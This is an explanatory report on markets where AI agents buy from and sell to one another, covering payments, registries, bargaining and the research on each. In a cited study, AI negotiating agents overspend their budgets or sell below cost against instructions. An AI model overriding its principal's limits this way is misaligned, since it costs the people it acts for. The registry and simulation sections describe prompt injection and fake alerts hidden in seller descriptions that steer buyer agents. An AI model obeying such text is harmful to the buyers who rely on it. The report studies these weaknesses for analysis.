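# Markets in which AI agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise

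## What an agent-to-agent market is and how much trade it carries

In an agent-to-agent market, AI agents do both the buying and the selling. An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model and repeatedly plans and takes actions toward a goal until it stops. A chatbot only answers questions, but an agent can search for products, compare prices and complete the purchase, according to *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals have long dealt through brokers and purchasing clerks. In an agent-to-agent market, the go-betweens on both sides are software, and a deal can be finished before either principal knows it has begun.

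Until recently software had no convenient way to pay. According to Visa (2026), web engineers in 1997 reserved a status code, 402 "Payment Required", for a time when people would routinely pay for content online. Fixed card fees made payments of a few cents impractical, and the code went unused. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that uses the code for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Companies have since launched marketplaces, agent wallets, and registries that list agents or their services so that other agents can find them.

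The main worry about such markets is speed. Two agents can find each other, agree and settle in seconds, while a person may need minutes or hours to notice that something has gone wrong. Stock markets met a similar problem in flash crashes, which are very fast, deep falls in prices followed by a quick recovery. Exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or halt trading when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Agent markets have no single exchange to halt. The strength of the comparison depends on what kind of trade takes place in agent markets, and three related things are easy to mistake for agent-to-agent trade.

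A shopping assistant is an agent on the buying side only. In OpenAI's Instant Checkout, for example, which the company withdrew in March 2026, ChatGPT passed information between user and merchant, and OpenAI said merchants handled orders, payments and delivery with their existing systems. In an app store of agents, a person or a company chooses an agent as a product, and the agent itself doesn't trade. Conventional algorithmic trading is closer to an agent-to-agent market because programs act on both sides, but they trade standard contracts on an exchange, at prices from a shared order book, and seldom need to check who the counterparty is. An agent buying a translation or a dataset has to find a seller, assess it, and agree on terms for something that may have no market price.

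### One purchase, stage by stage

When a Portuguese maker of garden tools needs a manual in Finnish, its purchasing agent first searches a registry for sellers and reads their agent cards, which are machine-readable descriptions of what each agent offers and how to reach it. It then looks for evidence that a translation agent is who it claims to be and has done decent work before. Next the two agents bargain over price, deadline and perhaps the right to a revision. Each has a reservation price, the worst price its side would accept, and they have room to agree if the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum. Then they commit, and each side owes the other something, or at least behaves as if it does.

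Payment is the best-documented stage. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the x402 sequence. The buying agent requests the translated file, and the seller's server returns the 402 code with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A facilitator, a service that relays such payments, verifies the signature, broadcasts the transfer to a blockchain and covers the network fee. The server then delivers the file. In this simplest form, commitment, payment and delivery happen in one exchange of web requests, and the buyer authorises payment before seeing any of the Finnish text.

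If the Finnish turns out to be bad, the last stage is a dispute, and existing protections mostly don't fit this example. A card holder can ask the issuing bank to reverse a charge, but stablecoin payments fall outside card-network chargebacks (Tech Times, 2026). Regulation E, the US rule on contesting erroneous electronic transfers, assumes that a human started the transaction. Visa, which has an interest in card payments, says that once agents pay other agents through chains, thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

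Few purchases today pass through all seven stages. According to Hodge, most x402 sellers charge a fixed price per call, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Agents have haggled more in experiments, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, than in open commerce.

### How far people have stepped back

People can be involved at different stages of a trade. A person may approve each purchase just before the agent commits to it. A person may instead set limits in advance, such as a budget or a list of permitted categories, and the agent then completes every stage alone. In other cases nobody reviews anything, and the principal learns of the deal from a statement, if at all.

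Requiring a person to approve each purchase holds the market to the pace of human attention. A spending limit caps how much one principal can lose, but not how fast agents trade. An agent with a $200 allowance can spend it over a month or in one second, and ten thousand such agents can together spend $2 million in that second.

Most consumer products give agents little freedom to buy without a person's approval. In June 2026 a Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the company expected people to approve most agent purchases at first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and is available for now to a limited group of ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to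 add rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*.

Walmart's Agent Profiles, which the retailer announced on 21 October for launch within a month, allow purchases both with and without human approval. Customers approve every purchase by default, but they can let an agent buy alone up to a cap such as $50, $100 or $200. According to the Polish trade outlet MediaNews (2026), Walmart reserves the right to ask for another approval even under the cap.

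AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, now lets a company give an AI agent a budget and decide which purchases still need a person's approval. In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), the head of the marketplace gives the example of an agent that is building a website and needs a sign-in service. He thinks the agent should be able to start a trial, and perhaps pay for a month, without waiting for a product manager who may not know which service to choose anyway. According to Solana Compass, the corporate-card company Ramp opened agent wallets in August to more than 70,000 business customers, whose agents can spend stablecoins against corporate budgets.

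In all of these cases, except perhaps some of Ramp's, the seller is an ordinary company. Two other products come closer to being agent-to-agent markets. On 30 June 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened OKX.AI, where agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). OKX also expects developers to offer applications to people there, so part of it is an app store. Agentic.Market, which the developers of x402 launched in April, has a website for people to browse and a software layer that lets agents search, filter and add services while they run, with no human intervention, according to ForkLog (2026). Many of its sellers are paid web services with no agent involved.

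No person approves payments on x402, which Agentic.Market runs on. Hodge observes that there is no point between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast at which to add a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue. A complete absence of human limits is probably rarer than this suggests, because somebody put money in the wallet and its balance caps spending unless it refills automatically. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) describes an October event in Abu Dhabi where agents bought coffee and paid one another for services without approval, using wallets that the organisers had filled beforehand. The agents had spent just over $1,000 by the end of the day.

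### How much trade there is

The figures the press repeated most often, from late April 2026, are about 69,000 active agents and 165 million x402 payments totaling $50 million, or roughly $0.30 a payment. Tech Times printed them as evidence of "real money moving without a human authorizing each individual transaction". TFTC, a bitcoin news site, traces them to Coinbase, which created x402 and released the figures around the launch of Agentic.Market.

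Other counts are more recent or use different methods. OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes a total from the market maker Keyrock, which looked at agent payments on blockchains generally. The data firm Artemis, working with Visa, excluded the wash traffic (trading with oneself to inflate activity) and test traffic it could identify. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a census of Base, the blockchain that Coinbase runs. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) summarises figures that the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis published in October. The averages in the last column are simple division.

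| Who counted | What the count covers | Payments | Value | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinbase, in Tech Times | x402 to late April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | $0.30 |
| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | agent payments on blockchains, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Artemis, for Visa | x402 to 21 April 2026, less wash and test traffic | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
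| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | x402 on all chains to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about $0.30 |

These totals can't be read as a time series, because three that all stop in April 2026 range from $15 million to $73 million, and Chainalysis's figure for September is about the same as Coinbase's for April. The average payment is also misleading because a few large transfers pull it up. Chainalysis found that 87% of the payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

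The larger problem is that a payment doesn't show who controls the wallets at either end, and because facilitators cover the network fees, anyone can push millions of payments through x402 at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues traced who had first funded each paying wallet, grouped wallets that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether the money ever left the group. By that test, 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a fully closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked cluster of wallets, and only 15% reached somebody outside.

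Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, nearly all in November 2025, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. One operator, lnpay, spread money across 337 wallets, which made 31.5 million payments to lnpay's own hub. About 98% of the $415,765 that arrived there went straight back to the original funder. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, none of it paid by the people making the payments.

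They do not call the 64% fake, since a platform that holds wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern, but they say it can't be counted as independent adoption. Genuine trade on Base over the 280 days could therefore be anywhere from $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached an identifiable service, to $20.3 million, the most that was not provably manufactured. Of the 811 distinct payees in the main x402 catalogue, only 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The pattern of payments is also unlike a market's, because money flows from a fleet of wallets into one operator's hub and mostly stops there, and the 40 largest hubs share almost no customers. However, a legitimate business that bills for metered use could produce much the same pattern.

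Hodge asked how many of the payers are agents. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total to $25.6 million. He then applied a loose test, which counted any payer whose amounts were small and varied, and a strict one, which also required activity over several months and either a public registration or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in sixteen months. He concedes that this may be too low, since an agent with a single job pays the same price repeatedly and looks like a script. That seems a serious weakness, since many agents have a single job.

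Neither study isolates trade in which the seller is also an agent. The closest source is a live, unaudited tracker, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, which by the end of October had recorded 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. In its data, 446 addresses account for 87% of agent payments. A fair guess is that independent agent-to-agent trade on public blockchains has totaled between a few hundred thousand dollars and $2 million to date. None of these counts include deals that agents settle by card or on a company's internal accounts.

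Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) reports an eMarketer forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026. That is about 27 times Hodge's raw x402 total since the protocol began, so agents buy far more by value from ordinary shops than from other agents.

For supervision, the number of payments may be a better measure than their value. The payments that Ling and colleagues counted averaged between five and six a second over 280 days. Much of that is operators circulating their own money, but it shows that the payment systems can carry trade at a rate no person could approve. Hodge adds that such payments fall below nearly every value threshold in existing controls but exceed nearly every count threshold, so a monitor tuned to human purchases handles them badly.

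Shoppers say they want to stay involved. In a survey by Okta, an identity-management company, which Digiday reported, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Another 67% said they were unlikely to, including 41% who would not do it at all. Among early adopters of technology, 62% said they were likely to. In another survey, which Talk Business & Politics covered, 61% wanted a "panic button" to halt a transaction at once, and more than half wanted spending alerts with time to veto.

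Respondents to such questions are probably picturing a pair of shoes or a flight, but the purchases x402 carries are more like a coding agent spending two cents on a call to a language model. Chainalysis found that the largest single category of purchase was model inference, the running of an AI model for a fee. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy inference within limits that the user sets, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). An executive at the compliance company Vanta told Shao that he expects agents to take over small, high-volume purchases of business software entirely, and people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

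## How agents find and choose one another

When people let an agent make small purchases, they also let it find the seller. The agent seldom knows the candidates beforehand, so its choice depends on which sellers a registry lists, how the registry orders them, and how the sellers describe themselves.

### From a listing to first contact

Many agent cards follow the format of Agent2Agent, or A2A, a protocol that Google released in April 2025 for handing work from one agent to another. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that more than 150 organisations support it. Under A2A, the buyer's agent sees the seller's card and later the progress of the job, but not the seller's model, tools or plans.

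A card for the Finnish translation agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Suomi Manuals",
  "description": "Translates product manuals into Finnish.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "translator.example:443",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
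  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "manual-fi",
      "name": "Manual translation",
      "description": "Portuguese or English to Finnish.",
      "tags": ["translation", "Finnish", "manuals"],
      "examples": ["Translate this hedge-trimmer manual"] }
  ]
}
```

A2A requires all of these fields except `examples`, according to *A2A agent cards* on specification.website. The `supportedInterfaces` field gives the address where other agents send requests and the message format they must use. A seller can list several interfaces in order of preference. The `capabilities` field covers optional features of the protocol, in this case sending updates while the job runs, and the two `default` fields give the file types that the agent accepts and returns. The `skills` matter most for trade, because an agent looking for a seller reads them to decide whether to make contact.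 Ghumare compares the examples in them to product copy. No required field holds a price or evidence that the translations are good.

The seller publishes the card at a fixed path on its own web domain. According to the protocol's documentation, A2A Project's *Agent discovery*, a buyer then needs only to find the domain. For example, Atlassian's *Agent Card schema* gives a public address where anyone can read the card for Rovo, an AI assistant, without logging in.

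A buyer needs a registry to find sellers it doesn't already know. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, its Agent Registry checks each uploaded card against the A2A format, then adds the skills listed on the card to a keyword index. The check can find missing fields, but it doesn't verify that the card's claims are true.

The tool maker's agent now searches for "Finnish" and "manuals", and the registry returns the matching cards. A2A's guidance on *Agent discovery* lets a registry return different cards depending on the client's identity and permissions.

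The registry then ranks the matches. A2A gives it little information for this, because a skill is only a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples, with no agreed meaning. Matching a job to an agent still takes a call to a language model or a hand-built table, as Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide.

A registry could also rank sellers by how often buyers have chosen them, which would favour whoever is already ahead. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing AI models and increasingly chose those that had answered correctly. In one run the most accurate model, Qwen3, ended with 58% of the questions, about twice the share that its accuracy implied. A model that joined halfway through got 12%, slightly less than the 13% its accuracy implied. The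 simulation had no registry, and the newcomer's shortfall was small, but a ranking based on past choices would probably add to the leader's advantage.

Before making contact, the buyer's agent should check that the card is genuine. A seller can sign its card digitally, and the buyer's software can use the seller's public key to verify that nobody has altered the text. A valid signature doesn't show who the seller is. Ghumare advises developers to decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key.

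The buyer's software makes first contact directly with the seller's agent, and the registry plays no part in the exchange. The software sends the job through the first interface on the card's list that it can use. The seller's agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own ID, which the buyer can follow until it ends in completion, failure, cancellation or refusal.

### Who lists, removes and ranks

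Registries differ in who can add an agent, who can remove one, and who decides the order in which buyers see them.

| Design | Who can list | Who can remove | Who ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own catalogue | Sellers that the company admits | The company | The company |
| Federated index | Members, under shared rules | Each member in its own part; all of them only by agreement | Each member, or a shared method |
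| ERC-8004 | Anyone with a blockchain wallet | Nobody | Anyone who reads the records |

A company that runs its own catalogue can remove a fraudulent seller at once, but it can remove a competitor just as easily. Buyers see sellers only in the order the company chooses.

A federated index would join the catalogues of several organisations, but public examples are hard to find. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a general arrangement in which several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and each gives up the power to act alone on the whole environment. If a registry worked this way, a member could hide a bad seller from its own users immediately but would have to persuade the other members to remove the seller everywhere. Sellers would have more protection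 from a single hostile operator, but fraud would take longer to remove.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and compatible chains. It defines separate records for identity, reputation and validation. Its registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment limits for agent markets.

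An agent's identity record is a token, a unique entry on the blockchain that somebody owns. It points to a registration file in which the owner gives the agent's name, description and contact points, which may include an A2A card. De Rossi and colleagues wanted the identifier to be "censorship-resistant", so no operator can delete the entry, though the owner can rewrite the file.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, has a reputation record where a client can score an agent from 0 to 100, add tags, and link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The client can revoke the score. Anyone can attach a response, so a seller could show that it gave a refund.

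The validation record holds third-party checks. A seller's agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result, again from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, verify a mathematical proof of how a model produced the output, or rely on secure hardware. A proof that a particular model produced the Finnish translation wouldn't show that the translation reads well.

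The *ERC-8004* draft includes a function that averages an agent's scores but leaves more elaborate ranking to outside services. In a forum debate on the draft, one participant objected that a single registry would force every agent to search for and identify others in the same way. Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that these records help a buyer judge a seller's identity and past behavior, but that no agent protocol yet decides who gets a scarce resource when many agents want it. If fifty buyers' agents pick the same top-ranked translator, the standard has no rule for dividing the translator's time among them.

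### How discovery fails

The simplest failure is a false claim. A seller writes its own card, so a registry that checks only the format will index any skill the seller invents. ERC-8004 can prove that a registration file belongs to a given entry, but Ethereum's draft states that it can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. An owner can also list its agent's identities on other chains, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the registries in use, describes these links as self-declared and unverified. A new agent could therefore claim to be a well-regarded agent from another chain.

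An impostor can also copy a trusted seller's card and change only the address, so that the seller's jobs go to the impostor. Ghumare describes this attack, which is called shadowing. Signatures help only if the buyer already knows whose key to expect.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many agents. A bad translator could open fifty client accounts and have each award it 100 points. To limit false feedback, the later draft of ERC-8004 has a seller's agent authorise each client when it accepts a job. This keeps strangers from posting hostile scores, but a dishonest seller can authorise its own accounts. The draft warns that Sybil attacks remain possible and suggests that buyers count only the scores of reviewers they trust.

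In practice, fifty accounts would be more than enough. *AgentValve* cites research on the deployed registries which found that feedback rarely came with evidence that any job had taken place. On every chain the researchers measured, a single top score was enough for the median rated agent to meet a buyer's trust threshold of 90. Requiring proof of payment would make cheating only slightly more expensive, since a seller's own accounts can pay the seller through x402 at almost no cost.

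A seller can also buy a reputation, either by paying real clients for good scores or by buying an agent that already has them. The owner of an ERC-8004 token can transfer it, and the scores stay attached to the agent's number. The new owner keeps the old record and can change the model and the registration file on the same day.

If a buyer's agent pays based on a score alone, there is no limit to how much the buyer can lose when the score is misleading. *AgentValve* proposes to cap these losses by limiting payments according to the trust that agents extend to one another. An attacker can create fake accounts and inflate the trust among them, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. The drawback is presumably that honest newcomers also start with little trust.

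The last kind of failure affects only buyers that run on language models. The buyer's model reads the card as text, and Ghumare reports that attackers can hide instructions in the card's descriptions and examples, a technique known as prompt injection. Some models will obey an instruction to ignore all other sellers, which a human shopper would dismiss.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how well agents choose and how easily sellers can mislead them. They built an open-source simulation at Microsoft in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The agents can search, exchange text, make structured offers and pay through a central server. The assistant agent doesn't initially know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the service agent doesn't know the customer's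 budget.

The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and only a complete match counts. If the dish costs $11 on average, the customer values a complete match at twice that, or $22. The customer gains $12 from a restaurant that charges $10 and meets every request, but loses $9 at one that charges $9 and has no live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

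The experiments covered nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open GPT-OSS-20b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

In the easier condition, perfect search, each buyer's agent received the three best-matching businesses and only had to question them and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They also did better than picking at random from the businesses that met every requirement, so they must have found good prices as well as suitable sellers.

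In the realistic condition, the agent wrote its own query and got pages of ten results, matched on the words in the menus. The commercial models achieved lower welfare than under perfect search, but still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes and ignored the amenities. The open models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b did much worse than under perfect search. The larger Qwen3-14b did badly in both conditions, stopping before it paid in some trials and buying far too much, with no apparent criterion, in others.

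Longer lists of search results made agents' choices worse. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from three to a hundred in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of the list's length. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more sellers was not associated with better outcomes. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to talk to more unsuitable sellers and accept their early offers.

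In the manipulation tests, some businesses changed their own descriptions to include invented awards such as a Michelin listing, made-up customer reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection, either as a plain instruction always to choose them or as a fake emergency alert that their rivals were under FBI investigation. Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the fake alert had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to send every payment to the manipulator, and the other tactics also raised its income. Cheap models are the obvious choice for purchases of a few cents, so the best models' resistance may protect little of the current trade between agents.

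### Why the fastest seller wins

The strongest bias was toward the first offer to arrive, and it appeared in every model, including those that resisted manipulation. Bansal and colleagues found that buyers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, but the ratio was only 4.5 in its mildest case, where GPT-4.1, choosing among contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A seller's place in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses wherever they were listed, and only Qwen3-4b showed a severe bias, in favour of the last.

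Suppose one translation agent answers the tool maker within half a second with a standard offer of $40. Another spends ten seconds reading the manual, notices safety warnings that need a specialist, and offers a better translation for $35. If the buyer's agent accepts the first adequate offer, the second arrives too late for its lower price or higher quality to matter. To win, the careful seller must answer sooner, by reading less of the manual or sending an offer prepared in advance. Other sellers will do the same, until none has a lasting advantage in speed and the offers are worse.

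The experiment doesn't prove that buyers lose by taking the first offer. The businesses in the test of list position were identical, and if those in the test of arrival order were too, taking the first offer did the customer no harm. Buyers would be harmed only if agents behaved the same way when offers differed. The losses from longer lists suggest that they do, though Bansal and colleagues present the connection as a hypothesis. A simple remedy would be for the buyer's agent to collect offers for a fixed time before comparing them.

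### Open networks and closed platforms

Bansal and colleagues let any agent in their simulation find and write to any other, to avoid "walled gardens", closed platforms whose owners decide which agents can meet. Real markets could develop as either open networks or closed platforms. In an open network, sometimes called a web of agents, anyone's agent can deal with anyone else's, much as any browser can open any website. On a closed platform, the owner also supplies the agents, perhaps free of charge. Meta's basic service agents for business pages, launched in March 2025, were available only to users of its own platforms.

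Whether agents deal with sellers directly or through platforms affects who earns money from trade. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia collect fees partly because they standardise how buyers and sellers deal with each other. That service is worth less if a customer's agent can talk to any seller directly. The agent can also switch easily between intermediaries, so they would have to compete harder and their profits should fall. They could still sell services such as vetting, insurance and help with disputes.

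The owner of a closed platform can filter out frauds and cover the cost of an agent's mistakes, which nobody in an open network has the authority to do for everyone. But closed platforms also tend to concentrate power. The owner controls access to its users and can charge sellers for it, as app stores do. Companies that already have many users start with an advantage, and a customer may end up with separate agents for work and private life that can't coordinate.

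An open network could also become concentrated. If most agents search through the same registry, sellers depend on its ranking, and paid placement will probably follow. Optimists argue that agents can consider far more sellers than a person can, so buying attention should matter less and honest reports from human customers should matter more. Magentic Marketplace gives some reason to doubt that agents will consider so many sellers. Most of its agents contacted only a few, and longer lists led to worse choices. As long as agents behave like this, whoever decides which sellers they see first will keep much of the power that platforms have today.

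### What a registry can and can't stop

A registry's operator can make a seller hard or impossible to find there for buyers that don't already know it. The operator can refuse a seller that has no verified identity, remove one after complaints, rank it lower, or hide its card from particular clients. On a closed platform that also carries the messages and the payments, removal can end the seller's trade altogether, which is why people suggest using registries to halt trading in an emergency.

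In an open network, removing a seller from a registry has much less effect. Once the tool maker's agent has the translator's card, which includes its address, it can send the next manual without consulting the registry again. The card stays on the seller's own domain, other registries may still list it, and x402 payments don't pass through a registry. A seller that has lost its listing can also return under a new name, with a clean record or a bought one. On ERC-8004, nobody can remove an entry. A search service can leave the agent out of its results, but other services can still show it.

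Removing an agent from a registry therefore mostly prevents it from forming new relationships. To end an existing relationship in an open network, somebody has to act on the agents themselves, the servers they run on, or the payments between them.

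## How agents bargain and what binds them to a deal

Once a buyer's agent has reached a seller, the two have to agree on a price. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept. Suppose the seller of a used camera won't take less than $30 and the buyer won't pay more than $70. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they split a total gain of $40. At $50 each side gains $20, and at $60 the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10. The price determines how they divide the $40, and they lose it only if they fail to agree.

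Two agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because neither knows the other's limit. A buyer that reveals a limit of $70 will probably pay close to $70, so both sides have a reason to misstate their limits. Aldridge traces the analysis of this problem to a 1983 model by Chatterjee and Samuelson. In the model's textbook case, each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Each side names a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the buyer names two-thirds of its limit plus $8.33 and the seller names two-thirds of its limit plus $25. A buyer with a limit of $70 therefore names $55, a seller with a limit of $30 names $45, and they trade at $50. But if the limits are $60 and $40, the buyer names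 $48.33 and the seller $51.67, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of $20. Under these strategies, a deal happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in the same year that when the possible limits overlap, no bargaining rules for two traders can complete every worthwhile deal while also rewarding honesty, leaving neither side expecting a loss, and needing no outside subsidy. A better AI model can't remove this obstacle, though it may win its principal a larger share of the gain.

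### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should haggle. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus whatever their agent had earned or spent. The agents posted offers and bargained in ordinary language on the company's Slack. They couldn't consult the employees, who met at the end to hand over the goods.

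Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, but participants learned which run was real only after they had filled in a survey. In that run, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

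In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about once in a thousand trials). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Opus items were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Anthropic cautions that the price effects may be overestimated if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

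The most striking case involved the sale of a broken folding bicycle. In an all-Opus run, the buyer's agent advertised for a bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bike needed and offered $55, and they met halfway at $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. That gap is far larger than the average one, so this example doesn't show the typical size of the effect. It does show that a strong model can reveal its probable limit before bargaining begins.

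People with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The bicycle's owner sees the $38 sale but not the $65 that another agent would have got. Principals' complaints are therefore an unreliable sign that agents are bargaining badly.

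Instructions to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded mostly cheap things with colleagues and spent the company's money. One asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted coworkers to think he was nice. Nobody had much reason to cheat, so this market is weak evidence about fraud. Strangers with more at stake would probably bargain harder, which might widen the gap between models.

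### Deals that break the principal's limits

An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), involved more models and higher stakes, though no real goods. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all since superseded, haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget, and sellers any price below cost. Talks that reached 30 rounds counted as failures.

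The researchers varied the buyer's budget. For a phone that retails for $100 and costs $70 wholesale, the five budgets would be $120, $100, $85, $70 and $56. The $56 budget is below the seller's minimum, so the right result is no deal, and any sale breaks one side's instructions.

Some buyers nevertheless spent more than their budget, and some sellers sold below cost. Buyers with plenty of money sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though their instructions listed it. Other pairs kept haggling without ever agreeing. Buyers with higher budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they were instructed to get the lowest price they could. A principal who sets a generous spending cap as a safety measure may therefore raise the price the agent pays.

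A few lines of ordinary code outside the model could stop an agent from exceeding its budget, because the code only has to compare two numbers, but they couldn't stop it from paying $95 for something it could have bought for $80.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The choice of seller changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while the choice of buyer changed it by at most 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. Project Deal found nearly equal effects on the two sides. The difference may be because Zhu and colleagues gave their sellers extra information. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but closed few deals, much as the 1983 model would predict for a seller that exaggerates its limit.

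### When several buyers want the same item

Competition narrows the range of prices left to bargain over. If a second buyer would pay up to $60 for the camera, the seller can refuse anything less, and the first buyer has to pay between $60 and $70. The range shrinks from $40 to $10, and the seller gets at least $30 of the gain.

With many buyers and sellers, a double auction can set one price for everyone. Suppose four buyers would pay at most $70, $60, $45 and $35, and four sellers would take at least $30, $40, $50 and $65. At any price between $45 and $50, exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade, and together they gain $60. The traders don't have to be clever. According to Aldridge, experiments in 1993 found that programs bidding at random came close to human efficiency, but only when a rule stopped them from trading at a loss.

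Agents that bargain by message have no such auction. A seller's agent may hold several conversations at once and must remember what it has promised in each. Buyers' agents that take the first offer they receive give up much of the benefit of competition between sellers, even when the sellers don't collude.

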